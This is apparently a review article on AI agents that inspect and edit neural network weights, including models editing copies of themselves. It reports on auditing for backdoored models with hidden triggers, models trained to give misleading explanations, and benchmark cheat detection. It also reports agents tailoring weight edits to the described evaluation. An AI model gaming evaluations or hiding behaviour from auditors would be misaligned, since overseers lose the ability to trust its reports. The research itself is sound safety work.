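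Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the circuit's task 76.7 per cent of the time, as often as HYVE did with the same underlying model. However, it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Its final answers didn't show which of these approaches it had used. An agent with access to its own checkpoint could similarly describe itself from its known behaviour or from published research, so a reader would need the experiment log to know whether it had inspected anything.

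Well-known models are a particular problem for these studies because an agent might remember published explanations of them. Khan and colleagues left out two tasks built on a famous circuit for this reason. They cite Haklay and colleagues (2026), who found that memorisation can undermine comparisons between an agent's answers and experts' published explanations.

Success on small circuits may not carry over to ordinary language models. The researchers tried HYVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, uses or appears to use to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for one that helped to produce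 it. The test covered only one circuit, so the ranking could easily change on another.

### Inferring what a model was trained on

The largest reported advantage for internal tools comes from working out what a model learned during fine-tuning, which is extra training on top of a finished model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave an agent this task in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had been trained on false facts about baking cakes, some on risky financial advice, and others to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word.

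The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. To convert these averages into words, they inserted them into a prompt to see which tokens the model would predict, and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 everyday questions. For the cake model, these methods produced words like "culinary" and text about baking.

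GPT-5 received these results and could send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. A second agent, a black-box tester, could only send prompts and read the replies. It received normal answers to the same 20 questions and could send up to 50 prompts of its own. Another model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

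| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, but the task was unusually favourable to internal tools. All the fine-tuning texts for a model shared a subject, and the model seems to have adapted by representing that subject even when reading unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during training, none of the agents averaged above 2. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An agent with an earlier checkpoint for comparison could therefore use this method to check whether someone had recently given its weights narrow extra training, but it would probably learn little about behaviour that came from its main training.

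The experiment also tests only part of what a self-inspecting agent would have to do, because the researchers chose and ran the measurements. GPT-5 interpreted the results and decided which prompts to send.

### Internal tools against behavioural tests

An agent with internal tools can beat a black-box agent simply because the black-box agent asked the wrong questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed *Pando* (2026) to separate this effect from information that only the internals can supply. They write D for a record of questions and answers, V for the model's own explanation and W for the output of an internal tool. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

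0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √[ ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ]

Here I measures how much information W gives about the answer beyond what D, V and X give. If the tool adds nothing new, I is zero and no gain is possible. If I is 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the gain can be at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. So a model that explains itself fully and honestly leaves little for an internal tool to add.

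To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A model might receive ten facts about a situation and answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong facts, and a third learned no explanation. GPT-5.1 received ten example decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

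| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking for an explanation worked best in the group where the explanation was honest. In the other two groups, the two methods that estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision did best, by about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. According to Zhong and colleagues, their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values, whether or not the model used them to decide.

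Even the gains from the better tools look modest next to the results of a simple program that Zhong and colleagues included as a baseline. The program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples, without using a language model or any internal access. It scored 78.5 per cent on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, although it had the advantage of being given the form of the rule. No method did well on rules that depended on four facts. Relevance patching scored 60.8 per cent on these, and copying the answer of the most similar example scored 59.0. The researchers also ran an automated search for better tools, but after 78 experiments over about 25 hours it had improved only slightly on gradients.

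*AuditBench* (2026) has auditing agents look for 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models. Black-box tools with a structured procedure for using them worked best overall, although internal tools helped with some targets. Agents failed to use relevant evidence that the tools gave them, and raw internal measurements were too long and noisy to be useful until the researchers filtered them several times. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditing agents had to find a bias that researchers had planted in a model. Black-box agents did much better on models that tended to put the bias into words (a correlation of 0.79).

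The results from Minder and colleagues and from *Pando* are compatible, because the agents faced different problems. If a model's extra training might have been about cakes, finance or cats, a black-box agent could spend 50 prompts on the wrong subjects, while the activations immediately reveal the right one. In *Pando*, all ten facts were visible from the start, and the agents only had to work out how the model combined them. Internal tools therefore seem most useful when it is unclear what to ask. They are also useful when the target's self-description is wrong, which is the most important case in an audit.

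### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Of the tools an agent could choose for looking inside a model, sparse autoencoders take the most compute and have a poor record. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench in January 2025, a benchmark that compares methods for detecting a concept in a model's activations and for steering the model towards it. They reported in the paper's title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

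Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, reached a similar result without any training, using an agent called HARP. They stored 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with the text around the token that produced it. The agent receives a new activation without its text and looks up the most similar stored ones. If the retrieved texts are all about music, for example, it averages their activations to get a "music" direction, removes that direction from the new activation and searches again with what is left.

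HARP was tested on ten concepts from AxBench. To detect a concept, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in that concept and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. HARP scored 0.89 and the sparse autoencoder 0.70. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.88. When the texts without the concept were on closely related subjects, HARP scored 0.86, the oracle 0.76 and the autoencoder 0.69. HARP also steered better than the autoencoder, scoring 0.20 against 0.02 on a measure that combines relevance to the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

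These results count against the autoencoder's labels as well as its features, because AxBench takes its concepts from automatically generated feature labels. If a label is wrong, the feature is marked down for failing to detect something it never represented. InterpAgent's French example shows that such labels can miss the main point. An agent that downloads a set of autoencoders relies on the same kind of labels unless it checks them, so the low scores are still relevant to it.

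Some of HARP's other advantages are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. On summaries of legislation, the first version of the database did badly because it held few legal texts, so the researchers added some before reporting the final result. Being able to do this without retraining is a real advantage, but they knew which subject the test covered. HARP's results against activation oracles at finding information that a model hides were also mixed, although the abstract describes HARP as better. HARP was slightly better at detecting which gender a model assumed its user to be, with 94 per cent against 91, but worse at finding secret words, where the oracle scored 80 per cent, HARP 73 and the autoencoder 51.

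Retrieval would suit an agent that can run a copy of itself but not train anything. Under Fan and colleagues' limits, recording 26 million activations would use 13 of the 20 forward passes. A database of these activations for one layer of the model they studied would take up about 266 gigabytes.

### Agents and targets were different models

None of the agents in these experiments studied a copy of the model it ran on.

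| Study | Model behind the agent | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Rott Shaham and colleagues | GPT-4V | Vision models |
| Minder and colleagues | GPT-5 | Fine-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 1 to 32 billion weights |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemma 2 models |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Coder 30B | Small purpose-built transformers, Llama 3 8B |
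| Balasubramanian and Feizi | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 2 9B |

None of the agents in these studies trained a dictionary on its own checkpoint, and the agents in Fan and colleagues' self-editing sessions could not do so under the sessions' limits.

The closest case to self-inspection in the table's experiments is the activation oracle that was compared with HARP. The oracle is a copy of Gemma 2 9B that its developers trained to answer questions about that model's activations. If being the same model helped, the oracle should have had an advantage over HARP, which was built on GPT-4o mini. It did better than HARP on secret words but worse on the other tasks it attempted. The two systems also differed in training, tools and underlying model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

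The skills these agents showed, such as writing measurement code and choosing comparison texts, would probably carry over to studying a copy of the agent, but their success rates may not. Most of the closed models are probably far larger than their targets, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their sizes. An agent that studied itself would face a target as complex as the agent. There would also usually be no known answer to check its conclusions against. In most of these experiments, researchers could check the agent's conclusions because they had planted the behaviour or built the circuit.

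A separate agent also does not necessarily share the target's faults. In *Pando*, some targets were trained to give the wrong reasons for their decisions, but GPT-5.1, which investigated them, was not. If one of those targets had investigated itself, the same training might have distorted how it interpreted the measurements. None of these experiments tested for this.

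## Experiments in which models read and edit the raw weights of other networks

In November 2026 several groups tested whether a language model could work directly on another network's weights. The models wrote networks that play simple games and repaired some faults, but they learned less from reading trained weights than the first report suggested. In the most successful repairs, the model could also run the network it was repairing and see how it behaved.

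### The MIT experiments

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the MIT post by Takehi and colleagues, describes eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra. According to its subtitle, language models can "natively" read and write weights. In some experiments, the researchers put the weights in the prompt and Astra answered in one reply without tools, but in others it could analyse the weights in Python or run the network. The table shows seven of the tasks, using the summaries in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026).

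| Task | Astra's access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Say which game a small network plays | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Recognised four games, though it called Freeway by the name of a similar game, Frogger |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | One reply | Repaired it by changing 3.5% of the weights |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | One reply, no tools | Scored 517, against 25 for a trained network |
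| Name the training language of three small language models | Python | Correct in all six attempts |
| Say which of two language models is sycophantic | Weights, then also attention patterns | Failed with the weights alone, succeeded with attention patterns |
| Write a network that plays Go | 0 to 50 forward passes | Beat two small trained networks with none, and one of equal size with 50 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Python and 50 forward passes | Raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% |

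Matthew Honnibal, who wrote one of the critical replies, counted only three experiments that used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers stress that working without training does not rule out computation, tests or feedback.

The language-identification task produced the strongest reading result. Each model had 7.2 million weights and processed text one character at a time. Takehi and colleagues removed the layers that connect characters to hidden states, so Astra could not look up which characters a model used. Astra still told the Python, English and romanised Japanese models apart. It also multiplied weight matrices together to find exactly which attention heads copy earlier text. Interpretability researchers had published this method years before, but it was not in the prompt.

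For the Qwen task, Astra had to find out why the model did so badly. The model reasons at length before answering, and on 93 per cent of the MATH-500 problems it kept going until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, often repeating itself. Astra studied its answers to practice problems and found a direction in the hidden state that stayed active during the loops. The MLPs in layers 15 and 19 were writing along it. Each column of an MLP's output matrix is the list of numbers that one MLP unit adds to the hidden state. Astra chose 64 columns in each of the two layers and subtracted some of the loop direction u from each column w<sub>k</sub>:

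w<sub>k</sub> ← w<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>k</sub> u

A column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. But one direction of 1,024 numbers and 128 strengths a<sub>k</sub> are enough to describe it.

After the edit, 33.1 per cent of answers hit the token limit. Accuracy also rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Инк. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, produced no significant gain. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that this model rarely looped, and that its ordinary arithmetic and algebra mistakes did not come from one local fault.

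### Written networks are close to compiled programs

The Alan Turing Institute's replication supports the claim that Astra can write networks. Roksana Goworek and three colleagues began work the day after the MIT post and finished in three days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. On two other games, its networks scored slightly higher than in the original experiment on Asterix (66 against 53) and lower on Seaquest (26 against 53).

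To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, researchers asked it to write networks for two versions of Breakout that did not exist elsewhere, one mirrored and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both versions. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, so Astra must have written the new networks from the altered rules.

The trained network's score of 25 is probably a weak baseline. It came from a network of the same shape that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method of learning from rewards. Goworek and colleagues think the training was probably poorly tuned, and cite another study in which PPO reached about 679 on Breakout, although that study may have scored the game differently.

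The written network works like a short program for playing Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Six units in the first layer track the ball's direction and predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and those into the second layer are so large that its units act as on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues gave these weights and the game's rules to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate copy of Astra, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

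Models also learned to write programs before they learned to write networks. Opus 5, released in July 2026, could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31.

Most neural networks do jobs for which nobody knows a short program. The replication included one such job, recognising handwritten digits. Astra had to write the network without seeing any images, and its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 10 per cent, comparing each image with the average image of every digit gives 82.0 per cent, and a trained network of the same shape gets 96.7 per cent. Astra built detectors for strokes, bars and loops, which worked well for 0 and 1 but recognised at most 23 per cent of the 9s.

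Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested nine models on 20 unpublished games. Each model received a game's source code with some levels removed, and had to produce a player that could also solve the missing levels. With feedback on their attempts, the four strongest models solved 33 to 56 per cent of the new episodes by setting the weights of a fixed network, while their Python programs solved 97 to 100 per cent. When the models could also design the network, they reached 68 to 90 per cent, but 93 per cent of the weights in these networks were exactly zero, and Lehmann describes them as "programs in network form". His rules prohibited fitting and search, which made this kind of network more likely.

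The models understood what they had built. Lehmann used their explanations of five successful networks to write down what should happen if he disabled each part, and then disabled it. Fourteen of 17 predictions were correct. For example, according to one model's explanation, a group of channels spread a signal outwards across the game grid to find reachable squares, and disabling those channels cut the success rate from 97 per cent to zero.

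The networks were also fragile. In 18 networks of the fixed design, adding random noise one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights reduced success from 51 to 31 per cent. The first stage of further training with PPO reduced it to 4 per cent. Writing a rough network by hand and letting training improve it would therefore be hard, at least with these methods.

### What models can read from trained weights

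Trained networks are much less orderly than networks written by a model, so reading them is a different task. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each saw four game-playing networks three times and still named the game in all 12 cases. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models were using the weights and not just guessing from the prompt.

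Most of the necessary information is in the first layer. The input to these networks is a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt explains what the channels mean, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and kind of object. If an object never appeared in a square during training, the weights for that input stayed small. A plot of weight sizes therefore shows where each kind of object appeared, including the paddle along the bottom of Breakout and the corridors of Pac-Man. Sean Goedecke, another critic of the MIT post, made such a plot with a few lines of code, and a person can often recognise the game from it.

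Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to see whether Astra could read anything beyond the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits one by choosing to do nothing while standing on it. Astra found the three-by-three pattern of holes and named the game in all three runs. But it thought that the player collected a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the action that actually hits it. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost perfectly but never realised that the ship was firing, and called the game Frogger every time. In the third game, the player stays on the middle row. Astra correctly inferred in only one of three runs that "up" and "down" fired shots, because they had strong weights but the player never moved vertically.

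Nazmus Sakib Ahmed found a similar gap in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave Opus 5.5 their weights as text, with no tools or dataset names. Opus identified CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten categories, with about 90 per cent confidence. It based this on the output weights, which fall into one group for categories 0, 1, 8 and 9, the vehicles in the dataset's standard order, and another for the remaining six, the animals.

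Ahmed then reordered the categories so that the vehicles were numbers 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Opus found the two groups in their new positions, but it still gave the categories their standard names, and it was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. It described cars and trucks as deer and horses. If it had followed the visual features through the network, the order should not have mattered.

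Opus also tended to mistake networks' training data for familiar datasets. It identified networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the tree category "frog", partly because of a feature it interpreted as dark green.

Opus's arithmetic was often good, however. Given two networks whose training had stopped after three updates, it inferred the number of updates roughly correctly. Training software keeps running averages and typically retains 90 per cent of the old value at each update, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggest three updates. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for anyone. The experiment shows that a correct dataset name is weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't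 show what Opus could do with Python.

### Finding a poisoned model

Safety researchers would like to inspect a model's weights for hidden behaviour without running the model, because running it can be risky. Takehi and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it. Goworek and colleagues tested it by giving Astra a folder containing the weights of two language models in plain text, each with 190 million weights, and telling it that one had been poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword, called the trigger. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

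| Comparison | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model and one poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless adapter and one that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and one with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Guessing would produce at least seven correct answers out of ten about 17 per cent of the time, so the second result could easily be luck. It would produce at least 23 out of 32 only about 1 per cent of the time. But the 32 trials reused the same four adapters, and Astra relied partly on which layers had the largest changes, a pattern that may not hold for other adapters.

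Even the perfect score is less useful than it appears. The model poisoned during training came from a separate training run, so its weights differed from the clean model's throughout. Astra noticed that some very rare tokens had trained weights in one model and apparently untouched weights in the other, and took those tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to write. Astra did not find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of the experiments. It had also been told that one of the two models was bad, whereas an auditor usually has a single model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

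### WeightBench and edits that cannot work

*WeightBench* has 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights, and it limits how much agents can edit and run the networks. An agent with Python and the weights can run a network by writing out the multiplications, even without the usual software. The test software therefore tracks the agent's calculations and flags chains in which the agent multiplies an input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the next matrix. The developers tested the system with 29 scripted cheats. It flagged 28, and the sandbox blocked the other.

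The score for a task is

S = S⁺ · e<sup>−αD</sup> · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1 E/E<sub>budget</sub>)

S⁺ is the gain on the task as a fraction of the possible gain, D is the loss on unrelated tests, u is the size of the edit relative to its limits, and E/E<sub>budget</sub> is the share of the allowed test runs the agent used. The constant α is about 2.23, so a 10 per cent loss on unrelated tests lowers the score by a fifth. An agent that achieved 60 per cent of the possible gain, lost 10 per cent on unrelated tests, and used half the maximum edit size and all its test runs would score 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.41.

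| Kind of task | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10 tasks) | 0.744 | 0.656 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network (13) | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network (6) | 0.829 | 0.569 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network without data (8) | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

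GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score is not comparable with the others because the model skipped the four tasks about reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of those tasks, and Sonnet on one. All the scores are lower bounds because suspicious runs count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody has reviewed any yet.

The impossible edits are the most relevant to the MIT results. A small edit can remove something that blocks an existing skill, such as a loop that keeps the model from reaching its answer, but it can't supply complex knowledge the model never learned. Agents received both possible and impossible tasks and should have refused the impossible ones. The Claude models were about as good as random guessing at deciding which to refuse. An agent that had the weights of the looping Qwen model and of Gemma 3 270M but couldn't run either model would probably also struggle to tell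 which one it could improve.

The benchmark is probably too strict to show the limits of weight analysis. The reference solutions for half of its tasks use something the agents don't have, such as gradient training. These solutions prove that a suitable edit exists, but not that anyone could find it from the weights alone.

### A repair in particle physics

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) give the best evidence that an agent can repair a useful network. Their target, OmniLearned, classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They set its threshold so that it recognised 80 per cent of jets from W bosons, but this fell to 54 per cent when they added one photon to each jet with a thousandth of the jet's momentum. Such a weak particle should make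 almost no difference, but the network had learned to treat weak neutral particles as a sign that a jet came from one particular training dataset.

The agents ran on Opus 5.5 and could make up to 50 queries, each returning predictions, activations or the score of a proposed edit. The researchers varied what the agents knew and measured how far the edited network's predictions were from the desired ones, on a scale where the original network scores 1.

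| Information given to the agent | Remaining error (median of three runs) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| The desired predictions for any jet, but no description | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.23 |
| The flaw, its cause and a rule that corrects it | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

The agents with the desired predictions restored the W-boson rate to 79 per cent, as did fine-tuning. The agents changed about 10,000 weights, against 63,000 for fine-tuning, and did less damage. After their edits, the network's response to real physical changes in a jet stayed within 1 per cent of the original, while fine-tuning weakened it by 10 per cent. The repair also helped with estimating a jet's mass, a task the agents had not worked on. When the researchers trained a new output layer for this task, the extra photon shifted the original network's estimate by 10.6 GeV (a unit of mass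 in particle physics), the fine-tuned network's by 5.0 GeV and the agent-edited network's by 1.1 GeV.

Results varied a lot between runs with the same instructions. The remaining error differed by up to a factor of three, and one edit changed 142 weights while others changed about 10,000. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that a single run is not enough to trust the method.

The agents also did not repair the attention head that the researchers had identified as the main cause of the error, which focused on the weak particle. Most of them built a small detector for weak neutral particles in an early layer and used it to hide those particles from the rest of the network. This was sensible engineering and required a good understanding of how information flows through the model, but an agent could do it without finding out why the original network went wrong.

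### Understanding or search

Much of the criticism of the MIT post concerns the Qwen repair. The edit raised the share of MATH-500 answers that finished within the token limit from 7 to 66.9 per cent. Accuracy rose by 40.2 percentage points, or about 67 more correct answers for every 100 additional answers that finished. A model that could already solve most of these problems but couldn't stop would produce this pattern, so the gain doesn't show that its mathematics improved. Curtis Pyke, whose review Goworek and colleagues cite, adds that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token.

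A change of settings alone can sometimes reduce looping. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a presence penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, on a different model that looped after pruning. With the penalty, the model solved 86 development problems instead of 71, and the number of loops at the limit fell from 44 to 25. Opus 5.5 also designed a weight edit for this model, using the model's activations on the development problems. On new problems, the edited model scored 4.8 points lower than the unedited one, a difference within the margin of error. The edit may have fitted the development problems rather than the cause of the loops.

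Astra's Qwen edit passed a stronger test, because the gains also appeared on problems outside its practice set and on IFEval, which doesn't test mathematics. This fits Astra's explanation that it had weakened a general tendency to loop. But Astra could still have found the edit by search, since any edit that stopped the loops would probably help on all three tests.

Astra seems unlikely to have searched blindly, because an agent that changed weights at random would have almost no chance of finding a good combination of 131,072 changes in 50 forward passes. Once Astra had recorded activations from looping answers, it only needed to choose a direction, a few layers and a strength, and test them. In the harness for a follow-up study, *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a single request can also return 512 graded answers and the activations that produced them.

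Methods that involve less apparent insight can fix the same fault. *Tree-Ising* (2026) uses a fixed rule to score how strongly each MLP writes along the loop direction, and it selects layers 15 and 19, as Astra did. This supports Astra's diagnosis but also shows that a simple calculation is enough to choose the layers. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) stops the loops with tiny edits found by gradient training. Yao's fixed program also repairs weights without a language model.

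Agents may also fit their edits to the test described to them. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Astra edited a small Qwen model to perform six tasks, under prompts that differed only in how they described the evaluation. When the prompt mentioned one wording of the questions, the edited models averaged 92.6 on one of five measures but between 4.7 and 32.3 on the other four. When it mentioned four wordings, the averages ranged from 59.0 to 84.7. Astra could evidently write a broader edit, but did so only when the prompt described a broader evaluation.

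In the same paper, another small Qwen model, given no examples in the prompt, averaged 1.5 per cent on the six tasks before Astra's edits and 91.0 per cent afterwards. The paper's title suggests that the edits build in what the model could otherwise learn from examples. That would be more than removing an obstacle, such as a loop, though the edits may still depend on abilities the model already had.

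Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called Astra surprisingly capable at "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". His description fits the evidence better than a direct ability to understand weights or a lucky search does. In the successful repairs, the agents collected activations, looked for a cause and tested an edit, as a human researcher would. They had a detailed understanding of the networks they had designed, but in trained networks they could often find a useful place to intervene without being able to explain much of the rest of the network.

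## An experiment in which a model edits a copy of itself

In the repairs described so far, the agent worked on a different and usually much smaller network. Fan and colleagues instead gave four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, access to their own weights. The 27B model repaired a damaged copy of itself. In 3 of 12 sessions on its undamaged weights, it also wrote an edit that made it significantly more accurate at mathematics, by up to 6.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can run useful experiments on its own checkpoint. But nearly all of the gain came from finishing more answers within the token limit, and the experiment can't show whether it helped that the editor and the target were the same model.

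### The task and the tools

Every session opened with the same instructions, which told the model that the weights were its own and asked it to get better at competition mathematics by changing them directly. They recommended that it look at wrong and unfinished answers, find the parts of the network that caused the failure, try changes of several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helped on fresh problems. If no edit reduced the failure without lowering accuracy, the model was to submit none. It was also not allowed to make an edit that caused it to stop thinking early on every problem.

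Each model had between 2.5 and 3.5 hours, up to 20 forward passes and 200 code runs, and no training, GPU or network access in Python. The Python session included helper functions that find the direction between two groups' average hidden states and weaken that direction in a matrix. With this method provided, the model had to decide which answers to compare, which layers to edit and how strongly, and whether the tests supported the result.

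The researchers supplied 3,000 practice problems and withheld another 1,000 from every session. An answer counted as correct only if the model stopped thinking within the token limit, normally 16,384 tokens, and then gave the right result. A common failure was to find the right result early but keep rechecking it until the limit.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When a model fails to improve its healthy weights, it is hard to tell whether it edited badly or no good edit existed. Fan and colleagues therefore also planted a fault at a known location. They replaced eight of the 5,120 rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of the 27B model with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's ordinary weights. The damaged copy got all 64 of its first practice problems wrong.

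The editor ran on the undamaged weights, but every weight and activation it could examine came from the damaged copy. The instructions said only that some values had become corrupted. The session went as follows:

1. The editor learned that 29.7 per cent of the copy's answers ran out of tokens, all of them in repetition, and that none of the finished answers was right.
2. It read the copy's hidden states, saw them grow from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, and suspected the early layers.
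3. It capped large weights at five times the median size. This made things worse, raising the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 31.2 to 68.8 per cent.
4. It divided the largest weight by the median weight for the output matrix of every MLP and of most attention blocks. The ratio was 1,397 in the layer-30 matrix and at most 162.3 in the others.
5. It capped that matrix and one in layer 0 at five times the median, which again made things worse.
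6. It raised the cap to 15 times the median and applied it to the layer-30 matrix and 19 output matrices in layers 0 to 10. In its first test, the edited copy solved 25 per cent of the problems.
7. In a longer test, 16 answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, so it submitted the edit.

The researchers then tested the parts of the edit separately on 200 held-out problems.

| Version of the 27B model | Accuracy |
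|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| Damaged, with the whole edit | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only the edit to the layer-30 matrix | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with only the edits to the other 19 matrices | 0.5% |

The editor had found the fault but misjudged its extent. Even after seeing the ratio of 1,397, it wrote that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers". Its edits to the 19 healthy matrices lowered the copy's score by 22 percentage points. The editor could probably have discovered this by testing the layer-30 edit alone, but the session ended with eight forward passes unused.

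The growth in hidden states in step 2 was a poor clue to where the fault began, because hidden states often grow with depth in healthy models too. The ratio in step 4 did identify the right matrix, and the editor could compute it without running the copy.

### Why the repair worked

The edit in effect replaced very large noise with much smaller noise, and did not restore the lost weights. The repaired rows had almost no correlation with the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.002), and their overall magnitude was still about ten times as large. The cap was 0.108, while the random numbers had a standard deviation of about 2.2, so about 96 per cent of them must have hit the cap.

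The cap reduced the noise to about 10 times the normal spread, which the model can evidently tolerate. While choosing how much damage to inflict, Fan and colleagues tested three noise strengths on 24 easy problems. The undamaged model solved 69.8 per cent. With noise at 20 times the normal spread it solved 70.8 per cent, at 60 times 66.7 per cent, and at 200 times none. So almost any edit that made those eight rows small would probably have worked, including one that set them to zero.

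The fault was also unusually easy to see, because noise strong enough to break the model was strong enough to stand out. However, the editor's measurement would not have singled out the damaged matrix. At 20 times the normal spread, the largest corrupted weight would have been about 140 times the median, while a healthy matrix in the same model has a ratio of 162.3. A harder test would use damage that leaves the sizes of the weights unchanged, such as swapping rows between matrices. The researchers suggest varying the place, kind and strength of the damage in future work.

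### The same repair on images

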